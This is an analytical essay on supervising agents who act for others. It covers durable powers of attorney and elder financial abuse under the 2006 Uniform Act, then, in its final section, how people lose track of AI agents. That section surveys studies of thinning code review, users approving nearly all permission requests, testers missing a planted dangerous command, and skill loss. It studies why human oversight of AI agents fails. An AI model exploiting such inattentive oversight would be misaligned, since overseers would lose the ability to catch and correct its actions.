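| Albany Law School, 1993 | 410 elder-law attorneys, service providers, judges and prosecutors | 66% | 94% believed that abuse happened occasionally or frequently |
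| American Bar Association section, 1995 | 854 of its members | 40% | Abuse cost the principal half of her assets on average |
| American College of Trust and Estate Counsel, 1995 | Unclear | About 30% | None reported |
| Uniform Law Commission board, 2002 | 371 lawyers | 64% | 24% had met more than ten cases |

The College's figures are inconsistent. Craft writes that the College surveyed 2,711 fellows and that 776 respondents, or 32%, personally knew of abuse, but 776 is 28.6% of 2,711. Perhaps only about 2,425 fellows answered, which would make 776 of them 32%. Or 776 may be the number who answered, in which case 32% of them, about 250 people, knew of abuse.

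English and Wolff, who reported the Bar Association survey, concluded that misuse was infrequent but harmful when it happened. Most of their respondents thought the advantages of durable powers far outweighed the risks. Boxx cites the College's survey in calling abuse "an admittedly rare occurrence". But 66% of the Albany respondents had encountered abuse, and in 48% of the encounters they described, they estimated that the principal had lost at least three quarters of her assets.

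Abuse could be rare even though most elder-law attorneys have seen it, because the surveys counted professionals who had met abuse, and a lawyer may deal with hundreds of powers in a career. Suppose each lawyer in the 2002 survey had known enough about 500 powers to notice any abuse. If agents abused one power in 500, and the cases were scattered at random, about 63% of the lawyers would have met at least one, which is almost exactly what the survey found. If each lawyer had known enough about only ten powers, agents would have had to abuse nearly 10% of them to produce the same result. For the 22 million older principals in the CFPB's figure, the first rate would mean about 44,000 abused powers and the second about 2 million.

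Nobody asked the lawyers how many powers they had followed, so the surveys can't distinguish between these rates. They have other problems as well:

- The cases were not scattered at random. If they had been, almost no lawyer in the example would have met more than ten, but 24% had. Some lawyers evidently attract disputes about abuse, and the lawyers on both sides of a dispute may report the same case.
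- Fewer than half of the Bar Association members who received the questionnaire returned it, and those with a story to tell may have been more likely to do so.
- Lawyers rarely hear about thefts that nobody discovers. A report on the problem in Virginia, *Financial Abuse of Vulnerable Adults and Durable Power of Attorney*, attributes the small number of known cases to the fact that most are never reported or recorded.

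The first two problems probably make abuse look more common than it is, while the third hides some of it.

Studies of older people do not rely on lawyers, but they measure more than abuse by agents. Craft cites a 2011 New York study that interviewed 4,156 older people or their proxies and compared the results with cases documented by 292 agencies. It suggested that the authorities hear of about one in 44 cases of elder financial exploitation (Craft's 2014 article gives one in 42). Financial exploitation includes stolen cash, forged cheques and much else that needs no power of attorney, so the study does not give a rate for agents either.

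Craft also searched for appellate decisions that mention a power of attorney near words such as "abuse" or "misuse". His yearly counts add up to 15 decisions from 1983 to 1992, 35 in the next ten years and 66 from 2003 to 2012. Over this period, however, more people were signing durable powers, and lawyers and judges were paying more attention to elder abuse. The number of decisions could therefore have risen even if the share of dishonest agents stayed the same or fell.

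Prosecutors can give exact sums only for the cases they win. In December 2025 a federal judge in St. Louis sentenced Shanita Gray to 100 months in prison for taking over the finances of a 74-year-old widower in a nursing home and stealing $453,000. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Missouri, in *Georgia Woman Sentenced to 100 Months in Prison for Defrauding Widower* (2025), the judge said that she had falsely claimed a bogus power of attorney was legitimate. The sum is one man's loss, and because the power was bogus, the case is weak evidence about agents whom principals actually chose. So is a case that the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Alabama describes in *Bessemer Man Convicted in Elder Fraud Scheme*. In September 2023 the defendant executed a power of attorney over a relative with dementia, who neither knew of it nor gave permission.

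### Honest agents who get it wrong

Honest agents make mistakes too, and they are worse off when the principal can no longer check their work. While Martina was well, Juan could ask her whether a payment was all right, and her approval protected him if somebody complained later.

Whitton observes that lawmakers have paid far less attention to honest agents than to thieves. A principal typically appoints her agent without involving him, and by the time he takes over, she may be unable to explain what she wanted. Her lawyer may be reluctant to answer his questions, because the lawyer represents her and fears seeming to represent him too. Alabama WINGS's *Managing Someone Else's Money in Alabama*, an official guide for relatives and friends, begins by acknowledging that its readers may never have been agents before.

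Some agents do not know the most basic rules. In 2003 the New York State Law Revision Commission criticised the state's statute for not requiring a notice telling agents they had a fiduciary duty. Pennsylvania already made agents sign a statement that they would act for the principal's benefit, keep her assets separate from their own, exercise caution and keep full records.

Even an agent who knows his duties may misjudge his authority. Modern forms describe it with short labels such as "real property" or "taxes", and the 2006 Act explains the labels in 17 sections that few family members will read. Whitton describes a client, Douglas, who names his wife as his agent and his 26-year-old son as her successor. He lets his wife make unlimited gifts and change beneficiaries, but gives his son much narrower authority and puts off telling him about the appointment. If the son has to replace his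 mother after watching her make gifts for years, he may reasonably assume that he can make them too, and so exceed his authority while trying to continue what his parents did.

Instructions can also become outdated. Whitton warns that writing expectations into the document may leave them "frozen in time". Suppose Martina, while well, told Juan to send her widowed sister $500 a month. Four years later, the sister has sold a house and is comfortable, while Martina's care costs more than her income. If Martina were still capable, she could settle this with one phone call. Now Juan has a clear instruction that nobody can cancel. If he keeps paying, he spends $6,000 a year that his mother needs, but if he stops, he may break a promise that mattered to her.

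The Act binds Juan only to reasonable expectations, and Whitton suggests that lawyers add more guidance to the document. The agent would first follow the principal's specific directions, then her general values and past conduct, and only then her best interest. Her best interest could include effects on other people that a reasonable person in her position would consider. This guidance would help Juan with questions that Martina never addressed, but it would help less with the sister's allowance, because he would still have to decide whether an old direction remains reasonable.

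The most common problems involve family money. Most agents are relatives whose interests overlap with the principal's, so under the 2006 Act an agent who acts carefully and in the principal's best interest is not liable merely because he also benefits. This suits most families, but it also means that a payment from Martina's account to Juan is weak evidence of theft.

Suppose Juan buys groceries for both households on his own card and transfers $300 a month from his mother Martina's account to cover her share. After two years he has taken $7,200. His sister works out that their mother's food cost about $250 a month, or $6,000 in total, and asks about the other $1,200. Juan says he spent it on prescriptions and petrol for trips to the doctor. Martina would once have known whether that was true, since she was in the car. Now she can't say, and if Juan threw away the receipts, he can't prove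 it even if he is telling the truth.

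## Who can check the agent in the principal's place

When Juan's sister, Ana, asked what had happened to $1,200 of their mother's money, she was trying to check on Juan as their mother, Martina, used to do herself. To do this properly, Ana needs information about what Juan has done, legal standing to demand answers or stop him, enough skill to recognise a bad transaction, and a reason to make the effort. Martina had all four while she was well. She received her statements in the post, could dismiss Juan with one sentence, knew roughly what a gutter repair cost, and had her own money at stake.

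The table applies the same test to the people who might replace her under the 2006 Act.

| Who | Information | Standing | Skill | Reason to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son or daughter | Whatever they happen to hear | Can ask a court to review the agent | Varies | Affection, or an inheritance |
| Protective agency | Can demand the agent's records | Can ask a court to review the agent | Usually good | Official duty, once somebody reports a problem |
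| Co-agent | Can look at the accounts | Can act alone and can go to court | Varies | Liability, but only for breaches he knows of |
| Bank | Sees payments but not the reasons for them | Can refuse, report or go to court | Good at spotting odd patterns | Weak, because it may usually trust the agent |
| Guardian | Can demand the agent's records | Can go to court but cannot dismiss the agent | Usually good | A legal duty and a court to answer to |

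### Seeing the records and going to court

Section 114 requires the agent to keep a record of everything he receives, spends and does for the principal, unless the power of attorney waives this duty. He has to show the record only if a court orders it or someone on the Act's short list asks for it. He then has 30 days to produce it, and can take another 30 if he explains in writing why he needs them.

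Ana is not on the list. NCCUSL kept the list short because it thought a capable principal should decide who learns about her finances, and it expected a guardian to take over the monitoring if she lost capacity. That is a good reason while Martina is well, since she may not want one child to know what she gives the other. It is less persuasive once she has dementia and no guardian, because the secrecy then protects Juan at least as much as it does her.

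Section 116 lets a much wider group ask a court to review the agent's conduct, including the principal's spouse, parents and descendants, her likely heirs, her caregiver, and anyone else who shows enough interest in her welfare. NCCUSL describes this breadth as a check on the narrowness of section 114, and thinks it may often be the only way to detect and stop abuse of an incapacitated principal.

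Ana can therefore take Juan to court, but she can't make him show her the receipts first. She has to hire a lawyer with only a suspicion and ask the judge to order the accounts. If the receipts clear Juan, she has wrongly accused her brother in public. If he did take the $1,200 and she stands to inherit half of the estate, winning is worth $600 to her. Section 117 requires a dishonest agent to restore what the principal lost and repay any legal fees he charged to the principal, but it does not mention the fees of the relative who brought the case. Relatives are much more likely to go to court over $200,000 than over $1,200, so they are unlikely to take an agent to court for taking small sums.

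An heir's interests also differ from the principal's. Ana might object if Juan spends $4,000 on the garden that Martina loves, but say nothing if he skimps on Martina's care, because skimping leaves more to inherit. Craft reports that relatives appear to be the biggest threat to older people's money, yet the Act relies on relatives to complain. This may still work when a brother and sister distrust each other, since each has good reason to watch the other.

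Ana's cheapest option is probably to call the local adult protective services office, the government agency that investigates abuse of vulnerable adults. It can demand Juan's records without going to court. But someone generally has to report a problem first, and the principal often won't. Craft notes that victims may be ashamed that someone close to them has betrayed them, and that people with memory loss are less likely to speak up.

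If Ana does go to court, Martina can ask the judge to dismiss the case, and the judge must do so under section 116 unless he finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke Juan's authority. Without this rule, any disapproving relative could put a capable woman's finances before a judge. The rule works badly in the months when Martina can still sign things but has stopped noticing what Juan does. Juan can give her the request to sign, and if the judge thinks she could still revoke the power, the case ends even if she has not read a statement for a year.

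The agent may also control evidence of the principal's mental capacity. Marie Failinger, a law professor, notes in the Mental Health Law & Policy Journal (2012) that an agent can invoke the principal's medical privacy to keep her family from seeing records that would show she was incompetent when she signed the power of attorney. The essay opens with the true story of an eminent surgeon who became paranoid late in life and gave legal control to a relative he had never trusted. A "No Visitors" sign on his nursing home door kept out friends and family. In his last hours, the home's administrator called the police to remove his wife, apparently on the relative's orders. His wife and sons knew him best and had the strongest reasons to object, but they could find out little about how he was.

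### Co-agents and banks

Martina might have tried to solve the problem by naming Ana as Juan's co-agent. Ana could then look at the accounts and, as a fiduciary, could probably demand Juan's records. But under section 111 each co-agent can act alone unless the document says otherwise, so either Juan or Ana could sell Martina's house without the other's consent.

Ana would have no duty to monitor Juan either. If she actually knew that he had breached his duties, or was about to, she would have to tell Martina or, once Martina was incapacitated, take reasonable steps to protect her. If Ana did nothing, she would be liable for losses she could have prevented. Because this liability depends on actual knowledge, Ana would be legally safer if she never opened a statement than if she read them all and hesitated to accuse her brother.

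NCCUSL advises against co-agents in most cases. A capable principal has to watch two people instead of one, and the two may fight over control of an incapacitated principal. Requiring both signatures prevents either agent from acting alone but makes the power awkward to use, especially if the agents live far apart or disagree. NCCUSL generally prefers naming one agent and a successor. This is simpler, but the successor has no authority until the first agent stops serving, so she is not much of a check on him.

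A bank has better information than most relatives. Virginia Freck's bank could presumably see about $53,000 a month leaving her accounts. But the lawyers in NCCUSL's survey complained mainly that banks and others were too suspicious of agents, with 63% reporting occasional difficulty getting a power accepted and 17% frequent difficulty. The Act therefore penalizes unjustified refusals and, in exchange, does not require anyone who deals with an agent to investigate him.

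Under section 120, a bank that receives a notarized power has seven business days to accept it or ask for supporting documents, such as the agent's certification or a lawyer's opinion. After receiving those documents, it has five business days to accept the power. If the bank wrongly refuses, a court can order it to accept the power and pay the legal costs. The bank can refuse if it believes in good faith that the agent lacks authority, or if it reports to adult protective services that the agent may be abusing the principal or knows that someone else has done so.

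A worried bank therefore has a safe way to act. But a bank that never investigates is usually safe too, because it may rely on the power unless it actually knows that the agent is misusing it. Under the Act, only the knowledge of the employee who handles the transaction counts. If Juan tells a teller at one branch that he is gambling with his mother's savings, and an unaware teller at another branch pays him the next day, the bank did not know of the misuse for the Act's purposes.

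### A guardian's power over the agent

Of all these people, a guardian comes closest to replacing the principal, but the law now gives him less power over her agent than it once did. Virginia's 1954 Act made the agent account to the guardian and let the guardian "revoke, suspend or terminate" any part of the agent's authority, as the principal could have done if she were well. The Uniform Durable Power of Attorney Act of 1979 also let a guardian revoke or amend the power of attorney as the principal could have.

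Section 108 of the 2006 Act still requires the agent to account to the guardian, but the agent's authority continues until a court limits, suspends or ends it. NCCUSL was following a trend, and it cites nine states, including Virginia, that had already abandoned the older rule.

The main reason for the change was respect for the principal's choice, since Martina chose Juan but a judge would choose her guardian. Under the older rule, a relative who lost a family argument could ask to become guardian and, if appointed, immediately dismiss an honest agent. NCCUSL wanted to discourage people from seeking guardianship just to get around the agent and take control of a vulnerable person. It thought a guardian should normally add to the agent's work instead of ending it.

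The new rule can make it slower to stop an agent who abuses the power. Suppose a judge appoints a professional guardian, Ms. Bell, to make decisions about Martina's care and property that the power does not cover. Bell asks for Juan's records and receives them 60 days later. They show that he has moved $40,000 into his own account. Under the 1979 Act, she could have revoked his authority that afternoon and told the bank. Under section 108, she has to go back to the judge, and Juan can still sign for his mother until the judge rules. In the meantime, Bell can report Juan to adult protective services and warn any bank she knows about, which may then refuse to deal with him.

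NCCUSL replies that if the agent's misconduct is the reason for the guardianship, the judge can end the agent's authority when appointing the guardian. That works if the family already has the evidence, but not if the guardian is the first person entitled to see the records and finds the theft after being appointed. A rule that let the guardian suspend Juan for a few weeks, until a judge could decide, would probably have protected Martina's money with little harm to her choice of agent. Virginia's 1954 Act already distinguished suspension from revocation.

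A guardian may also provide no check on the agent. Section 108 lets the principal nominate her own guardian in the power of attorney, and NCCUSL observes that she will typically choose her agent. If the judge follows her wishes, the agent will have to account to himself as guardian, and only the court will be left to supervise him.

### The house sold to a friend

Suppose Martina, who has no guardian, has moved into a nursing home and can no longer follow her affairs. Juan sells her house, worth $300,000, to his friend Luis for $190,000.

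| When | Who could learn of it | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Juan and Luis | Nobody else has to hear that the house is for sale |
| At the closing | Whoever handles the paperwork, and a lender if Luis borrows | They check that Juan has authority, and the Act does not make them ask whether the price is fair |
| Days later | Martina's bank, and anyone who reads the county land records | The bank sees a large deposit, and the records show an ordinary sale |
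| Weeks or months later | Ana, when she drives past and sees Luis's car | She may not know the price and cannot demand Juan's records |
| After a report or a lawsuit | The protective agency or a judge | They still need evidence of what the house was worth |
| After Martina's death | Her executor, who can demand the records | The executor may be Juan |

Most of the people who learn of the sale early have no reason to question it. Ana does, but she learns of it late and largely by chance, possibly not until the funeral if she lives abroad.

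Ana might also be wrong about the sale. The roof may have needed $60,000 of work, or Juan may have needed money quickly for the nursing home and saved a broker's commission by selling to someone he knew. Martina would have known whether the roof leaked, but Ana has to find an appraiser to estimate what the house was worth on the day of the sale, and that becomes harder once Luis has replaced the kitchen.

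If Martina proves that Juan sold the house too cheaply as a favour to Luis, section 117 makes Juan liable for $110,000. He may not have the money, because the benefit went to Luis. Whether Martina can get the house back probably depends on what Luis knew. The Act protects someone who relies in good faith on a notarized power without actually knowing that the agent is misusing it. Luis loses that protection if he knew that Juan was doing him a favour at Martina's expense. But if Luis has already sold the house to a stranger at full price, Martina will probably have to settle for money.

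### Punishing harm and limiting power

Failinger sorts the possible legal responses using a distinction from Bray's *Power Rules* (2010). A harm rule penalizes a powerful person if he injures a vulnerable one, while a power rule limits how much power he can acquire over her. The $110,000 liability is a harm rule. A clause forbidding Juan to sell the house without Ana's signature would be a power rule.

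Harm rules leave the agent free to act, which suits honest agents, but they depend on somebody discovering the harm. The New York study that Craft cites suggested that the authorities hear of about one case of elder financial exploitation in 44. If the same were true of thefts by agents, and courts made every reported thief repay what he took, an agent who stole $10,000 would repay about $227 on average. To make theft unprofitable on average, courts would have to collect about 44 times what he took. The prospect of prison and shame also deters some theft, but probably not by an agent who is confident that nobody will look.

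Heavier penalties also have a drawback, because honest agents fear them. Failinger reports an argument that stricter liability without clearer duties will deter relatives and friends who lack business skills from serving as agents. The principal might then have to hire an expensive professional or accept a guardian before she needs one.

Under section 201 of the 2006 Act, an agent has no power to make gifts, change beneficiaries, create or alter a living trust, or do several other risky things unless the document expressly allows it. Even with authority to make gifts, an agent who is not the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant cannot use it to benefit himself or his dependants unless the document says so. Ronald Slomski's mother, who redirected his pension away from his stepdaughters, would have needed express authority to change the beneficiaries.

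A rule of this kind makes the supervisor's job much easier. A pension company can read Slomski's power of attorney and see whether it mentions beneficiaries, even though it can't know what he wanted for his stepdaughters. It only has to refuse a request that the document does not support, which it can do without knowing the family or taking sides in a quarrel.

The rule can also restrict an honest agent. A daughter may have to stop her mother's annual gifts to the grandchildren because nobody initialled the line authorizing gifts. And the rule would not reliably have caught Juan, because selling a house is not on section 201's list. Ana could argue that $110,000 of the deal was a gift to Luis, which Juan had no authority to make, but the deed describes a sale, and the clerk who records it has no reason to question that.

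Failinger concludes that harm rules have largely failed to stop the abuse of durable powers. The evidence can't support that conclusion, because nobody knows how common the abuse is, and only eight states and the Virgin Islands had adopted the 2006 Act by 2010. Her narrower claim, that the Act's protections are not enough to prevent exploitation, fits the house sale well.

### Court supervision and the alternatives

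The most direct remedy would be to make every agent report to a court once the principal loses capacity. Failinger, citing Boxx, reports that by 2001 North Carolina already required the agent to record the power when the principal lost capacity, file inventories of the property he held and account to the court. Tennessee let relatives demand that he post a bond to cover losses from wrongdoing. Mann, in *It's Not Ok, Boomer*, also blames much of the misuse on a lack of oversight, and says the power's ease of use brings "ease of abuse".

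One could object that this much monitoring would turn the power into a guardianship. If Juan has to file inventories and annual accounts, Martina bears much of the expense she signed the power to avoid, and an honest son with a job may refuse to serve as agent.

Court supervision might not provide enough protection to justify the expense. Kohn (2018), a law professor, told a US Senate committee that the monitoring of guardians is "typically anemic" and that courts lack the resources to do it. Failinger expects courts to rubber-stamp or ignore most reports unless someone outside the court cares enough to check them. A clerk who receives Juan's accounts would see a house sale at $190,000 and a matching deposit, and would have to know what houses on that street sell for to notice anything wrong.

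Boxx would instead make the agent's duties clearer, both to curb abuse and to make powers of attorney more useful. Clearer duties should help an honest agent who doesn't know what the law expects, and they give a judge a firmer standard for deciding a case, but the case wouldn't reach court any sooner.

Kohn proposes, as Failinger describes it, that the law require the agent to notify and consult the principal for as long as she has any capacity to review his plans. In 2006 only six states required the agent to communicate with the principal. If Juan has to tell Martina that he means to sell the house to Luis, she may not be able to judge the price, but she might mention the sale to Ana on Sunday. Failinger accepts that consultation would not prevent most abuse, though it might lead a principal to ask other people about the agent's plans on her better days. Consultation takes little effort,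 but it does nothing for a principal in a coma, and a dishonest agent can falsely claim that he consulted the principal.

A public register would let relatives and banks find out that a power of attorney exists. Kent argues in *Misuse of Enduring Powers of Attorney* that a central register in New Zealand would help to monitor the use and misuse of these powers.

The principal can also appoint her own monitor. The New York State Law Revision Commission's 2003 report has a section on a "designated recipient" of the agent's transaction records. A Better Health While Aging programme on drafting these documents recommends having the agent account to a third party, requiring a second signature for major transactions, and giving somebody else the power to revoke. Nothing in the 2006 Act seems to prevent this. Section 114's limits on disclosure are defaults that the document can change, and a power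 can provide for its own termination, so Martina could write that Juan's authority ends if Ana says so in writing.

A monitor of this kind can pass all four parts of the test without a court. Martina can choose someone who understands money, give her the right to see the records and stop the agent, and pay her for the work. Most of the expense falls on families who want the protection. But Martina has to think of this while she is well and trusts Juan, which is when she is least likely to see the need. Somebody like Daniel, who fills in a form before a trip abroad, will probably never think of it. Martina also has to choose the monitor's powers carefully. If Ana only receives quarterly accounts, she may learn about Luis three months after he has moved in, but if the deed needs her signature, she will hear about the sale before it happens.

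## How people lose track of what their AI agents do

Martina stopped checking Juan's work because she became ill, but a healthy, mentally capable person may also stop checking her AI agent's work once she can no longer judge what it is doing. The law does not treat this loss of understanding as incapacity, since she can still sign contracts, give orders and switch the agent off. But she has lost the ability to notice its mistakes, probably the first part of supervision that Martina lost too.

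Suppose that Helen, a landlord with 30 flats, gives an AI agent access to her email and a bank account. It answers tenants, books repairs, pays contractors and chases late rent. At first she reads everything it does. Two years later she reads very little and could not say with confidence whether the agent is doing the job well. Any of four things may have happened:

- The agent takes more actions than she has time to read.
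- It has taken on work that she never understood, such as her tax returns.
- She used to know what a boiler repair should cost, but she has not priced one for two years and has forgotten.
- The agent's records list what it did and leave out why.

In the first case Helen's judgement is as good as ever, but she has stopped using it. In the second and third she could read every line and still miss the mistakes. In the fourth she may know her business well but lack the facts she needs to judge a decision.

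### What Helen's checks can find

Suppose the agent takes 400 actions a month and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, so about four are wrong in a typical month. The probability that n actions are all correct is 0.99^n. If Helen checks n actions at random and recognises every error she sees, the probability that she finds at least one error is 1 − 0.99^n. If she recognises only half of the errors she sees, it falls to 1 − 0.995^n.

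| Actions Helen checks | Chance of finding an error if she recognises all she sees | Chance if she recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 98% | 87% |
| 200 | 87% | 63% |
| 40 | 33% | 18% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |

If Helen gets busy and checks 40 actions instead of 200, her chance of finding an error falls from 87% to 33%. She can regain this lost attention by clearing a few evenings. If she instead loses understanding, so that she still checks 200 actions but recognises only half of the errors, her chance is 63%, about what 100 checks would have given her before. To get back to 87%, she would have to check all 400 actions, twice as many as before.

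This is a mild version of lost understanding, because it assumes that she misses errors at random. She more likely misses particular kinds. She may spot every double payment but know nothing about the rules on tenants' deposits, in which case she can read all 400 actions and never find an unlawful deduction.

Finding one error is also a low standard. If Helen makes 200 checks and recognizes every error she sees, she catches two of the month's four errors on average, and the other two go through. Finding one is mainly useful as a warning to look further.

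### Too many actions to read

Most of the evidence comes from programming, which accounted for nearly half of the agent actions that the AI company Anthropic sampled from its business customers in early 2026. Programmers also leave good records. They propose changes to a product's code as "pull requests", which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges them into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Staff reached it in the tenth month. By the end of the study period, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

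Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written review comment, which is better evidence that somebody thought about the change, fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that got automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

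If the volumes and percentages start from the same months, people more than doubled their reviewing, but the number of pull requests they let through unreviewed still grew ninefold. For every 100 pull requests before the change, they reviewed 89 and let 11 through. Later there were 310, of which they reviewed about 211 and let 99 through.

He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that the AI-labelled ones were no less likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. Reviewers seem to have had too little attention for everybody's code, rather than letting AI's work through because they trusted it more.

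It is harder to tell whether the thinner review did any harm. He and colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat", although a footnote gives a decline from 91% to 85%. The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, also stayed flat or fell slightly. Perhaps much of the old reviewing had achieved little, or the automated reviewers were good enough. But as the researchers point out, the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once the check before merging has become more lenient. The revert rate also misses faults that nobody has noticed. The researchers read the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out defects, incidents or code that is harder to maintain.

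One company that pushed AI hard may be unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use throughout the period studied. The rate was typically lower for pull requests with detectable AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

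The same paper reports much lower review rates for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. Their rate dropped below 30% in the full data and to a median of 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so some of the difference reflects how they worked before.

### Approving without reading

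A veto over every action does not solve the problem if the user stops reading what she approves. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before each command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users have stopped reading, because most of the commands are probably safe.

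Anthropic tested how people respond to an unsafe permission request from an AI agent. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

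The company used these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the company had a product to promote, and the testers worked in a test environment where none of their own files were at risk, so people guarding their own work might do considerably better. The decline over a session is more informative, though the testers who got through 50 requests may have differed from the rest.

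As a rough estimate, if Helen had to approve all 400 actions and was as alert as the average tester, she would stop at least one error in 42% of months. She could do as well by ignoring the requests and reading 54 randomly chosen actions, if she read them carefully enough to recognise every error.

### Fewer checks, better aimed

That comparison gives the users some support. Someone who stops approving every step may be supervising more sensibly, by saving her attention for the actions that matter. Suppose Helen knows that half of the agent's errors fall among 40 actions she can pick out in advance, such as large payments, new contracts and letters about deposits. Each of the 40 then has a 5% chance of being wrong. If she reads only those, she has an 87% chance (1 − 0.95^40) of finding at least one error, the same as from 200 random checks. The errors she catches are probably also the expensive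 ones.

Some experienced users seem to stop approving each of their agent's actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of them, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, on around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

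The Decoder observes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of steps uninterrupted. This is compatible with good supervision, since someone who steps in at the right moments should leave most steps alone. But the interruption rate is a poor measure of whether users choose those moments well. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it. Nobody counted the errors that users let pass.

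However, Anthropic found that among its business customers, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. One might expect the reverse if people checked riskier work more closely. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical on long tasks and that experienced users may be doing most of the complex ones.

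The kinds of changes people merge without review are better evidence that they choose what to check. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at projects that merge some pull requests without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactors (which reorganize code without changing what it does) and 25% of their bug fixes. For human work, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. The paper infers that projects choose what to review by perceived risk. It also finds that merging without review is uncommon overall and that the rate for agents' changes has been falling, which is a reason not to generalize from one company with a productivity target.

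However, perceived risk can differ from real risk. Projects rely on tests to catch faulty code, so an agent's bad test can let later mistakes through for months. A team that skips 69% of those changes may be focusing on the wrong ones.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run individual commands. A plan is short and is about what the user wants, so the user is well placed to judge it. Helen would probably do better to approve a monthly repairs budget than each email to a plumber, though she would still have to find out whether the agent kept to the budget.

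On balance, the opposing reading seems right about what many experienced programmers are trying to do. But their approach has not yet passed the kind of test that step-by-step approval failed, in which researchers plant errors and count how many of them people catch. It also depends on the user knowing where errors are likely, and a user who no longer understands the work doesn't know that.

### Work beyond the user's expertise

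Helen's agent prepares her tax return and enters the cost of a new roof as a repair. She reads the entry, sees that the roof and the price are correct, and approves it. If the tax rules treat a new roof differently from a repair, she has missed an error that an accountant would have caught quickly. The agent's work has gone beyond what she ever knew, though she has not lost any ability.

People can easily lose track of what their AI agents do because the agents make most of the detailed choices. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

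Users who knew the subject got better results. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' still ended in success that Anthropic could verify. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without writing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Across all sessions, verified success was 15% for novices and 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the benefit came with a working knowledge of the subject, and deep expertise added only a little.

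These figures are probably evidence about supervision, but weaker evidence than they seem. An AI model rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, so the expert group partly consists of people who catch mistakes. One sign of success was the user saying the work was right, but it is doubtful that a novice can judge this. Helen, for example, would have told the agent that her tax return looked fine.

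Experts also have more to read. An expert's instruction typically led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's. A user who learns the subject well enough to supervise the agent may give it more work than she has time to check.

Colleagues could make up for what a user doesn't know, but in open-source software they may not be doing so. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person together with an AI closed without explicit review. About two thirds of them (67.5%) came from people who did not own the code they were changing. Reviewers approved contributions from these less established developers faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The opposite was true of human-only work. Some of the changes may have been trivial, but one would generally want a second person to check AI-assisted changes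 by people who don't own the code.

### Skills lost through disuse

To show that people lose a skill by handing it to an AI, researchers would have to measure experts, let them rely on the AI for a long time and then measure them again without it, and few have done so. The nearest study comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence on the question, by Budzyń and colleagues. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and after their centres began routinely using AI to spot growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the change and 22.4% of 648 after it.

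A drop of six percentage points matters to patients, and these were skilled doctors doing familiar work. But the study was not randomised, and the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones. Three months is also a short time to forget how to recognise a growth. The doctors may have kept the skill but become used to the computer prompting them to look, so the problem may be partly one of attention.

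Experiments on students and workers use random assignment more often, but most of them measure something else. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn a skill in the first place. They gave 52 mostly junior software engineers a task with an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant, then quizzed everyone without it. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic's account of the trial. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be chance.

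The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out what is wrong with code and why, which is the skill a supervisor needs most. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. People who had it do the work or fix their errors averaged under 40%, while those who asked it to explain things averaged 65% or more. These groups were small, with two to seven members each. People also chose their own methods, so keener engineers may have asked better questions.

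Other studies suggest that people remember less of the work they did with AI and try less hard after it is taken away. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 48% of the 29 students who had AI help could accurately recall a line of the code they had just submitted, compared with 85% of the 26 who had none. On one task the students without AI worked nearly twice as long, which may explain some of the difference. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people did a reading task, some of them with AI. After the researchers took the AI away, those who had used it solved 76% of the remaining problems, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped more of them. The drop was presumably in effort, since people don't lose the ability to read during an experiment.

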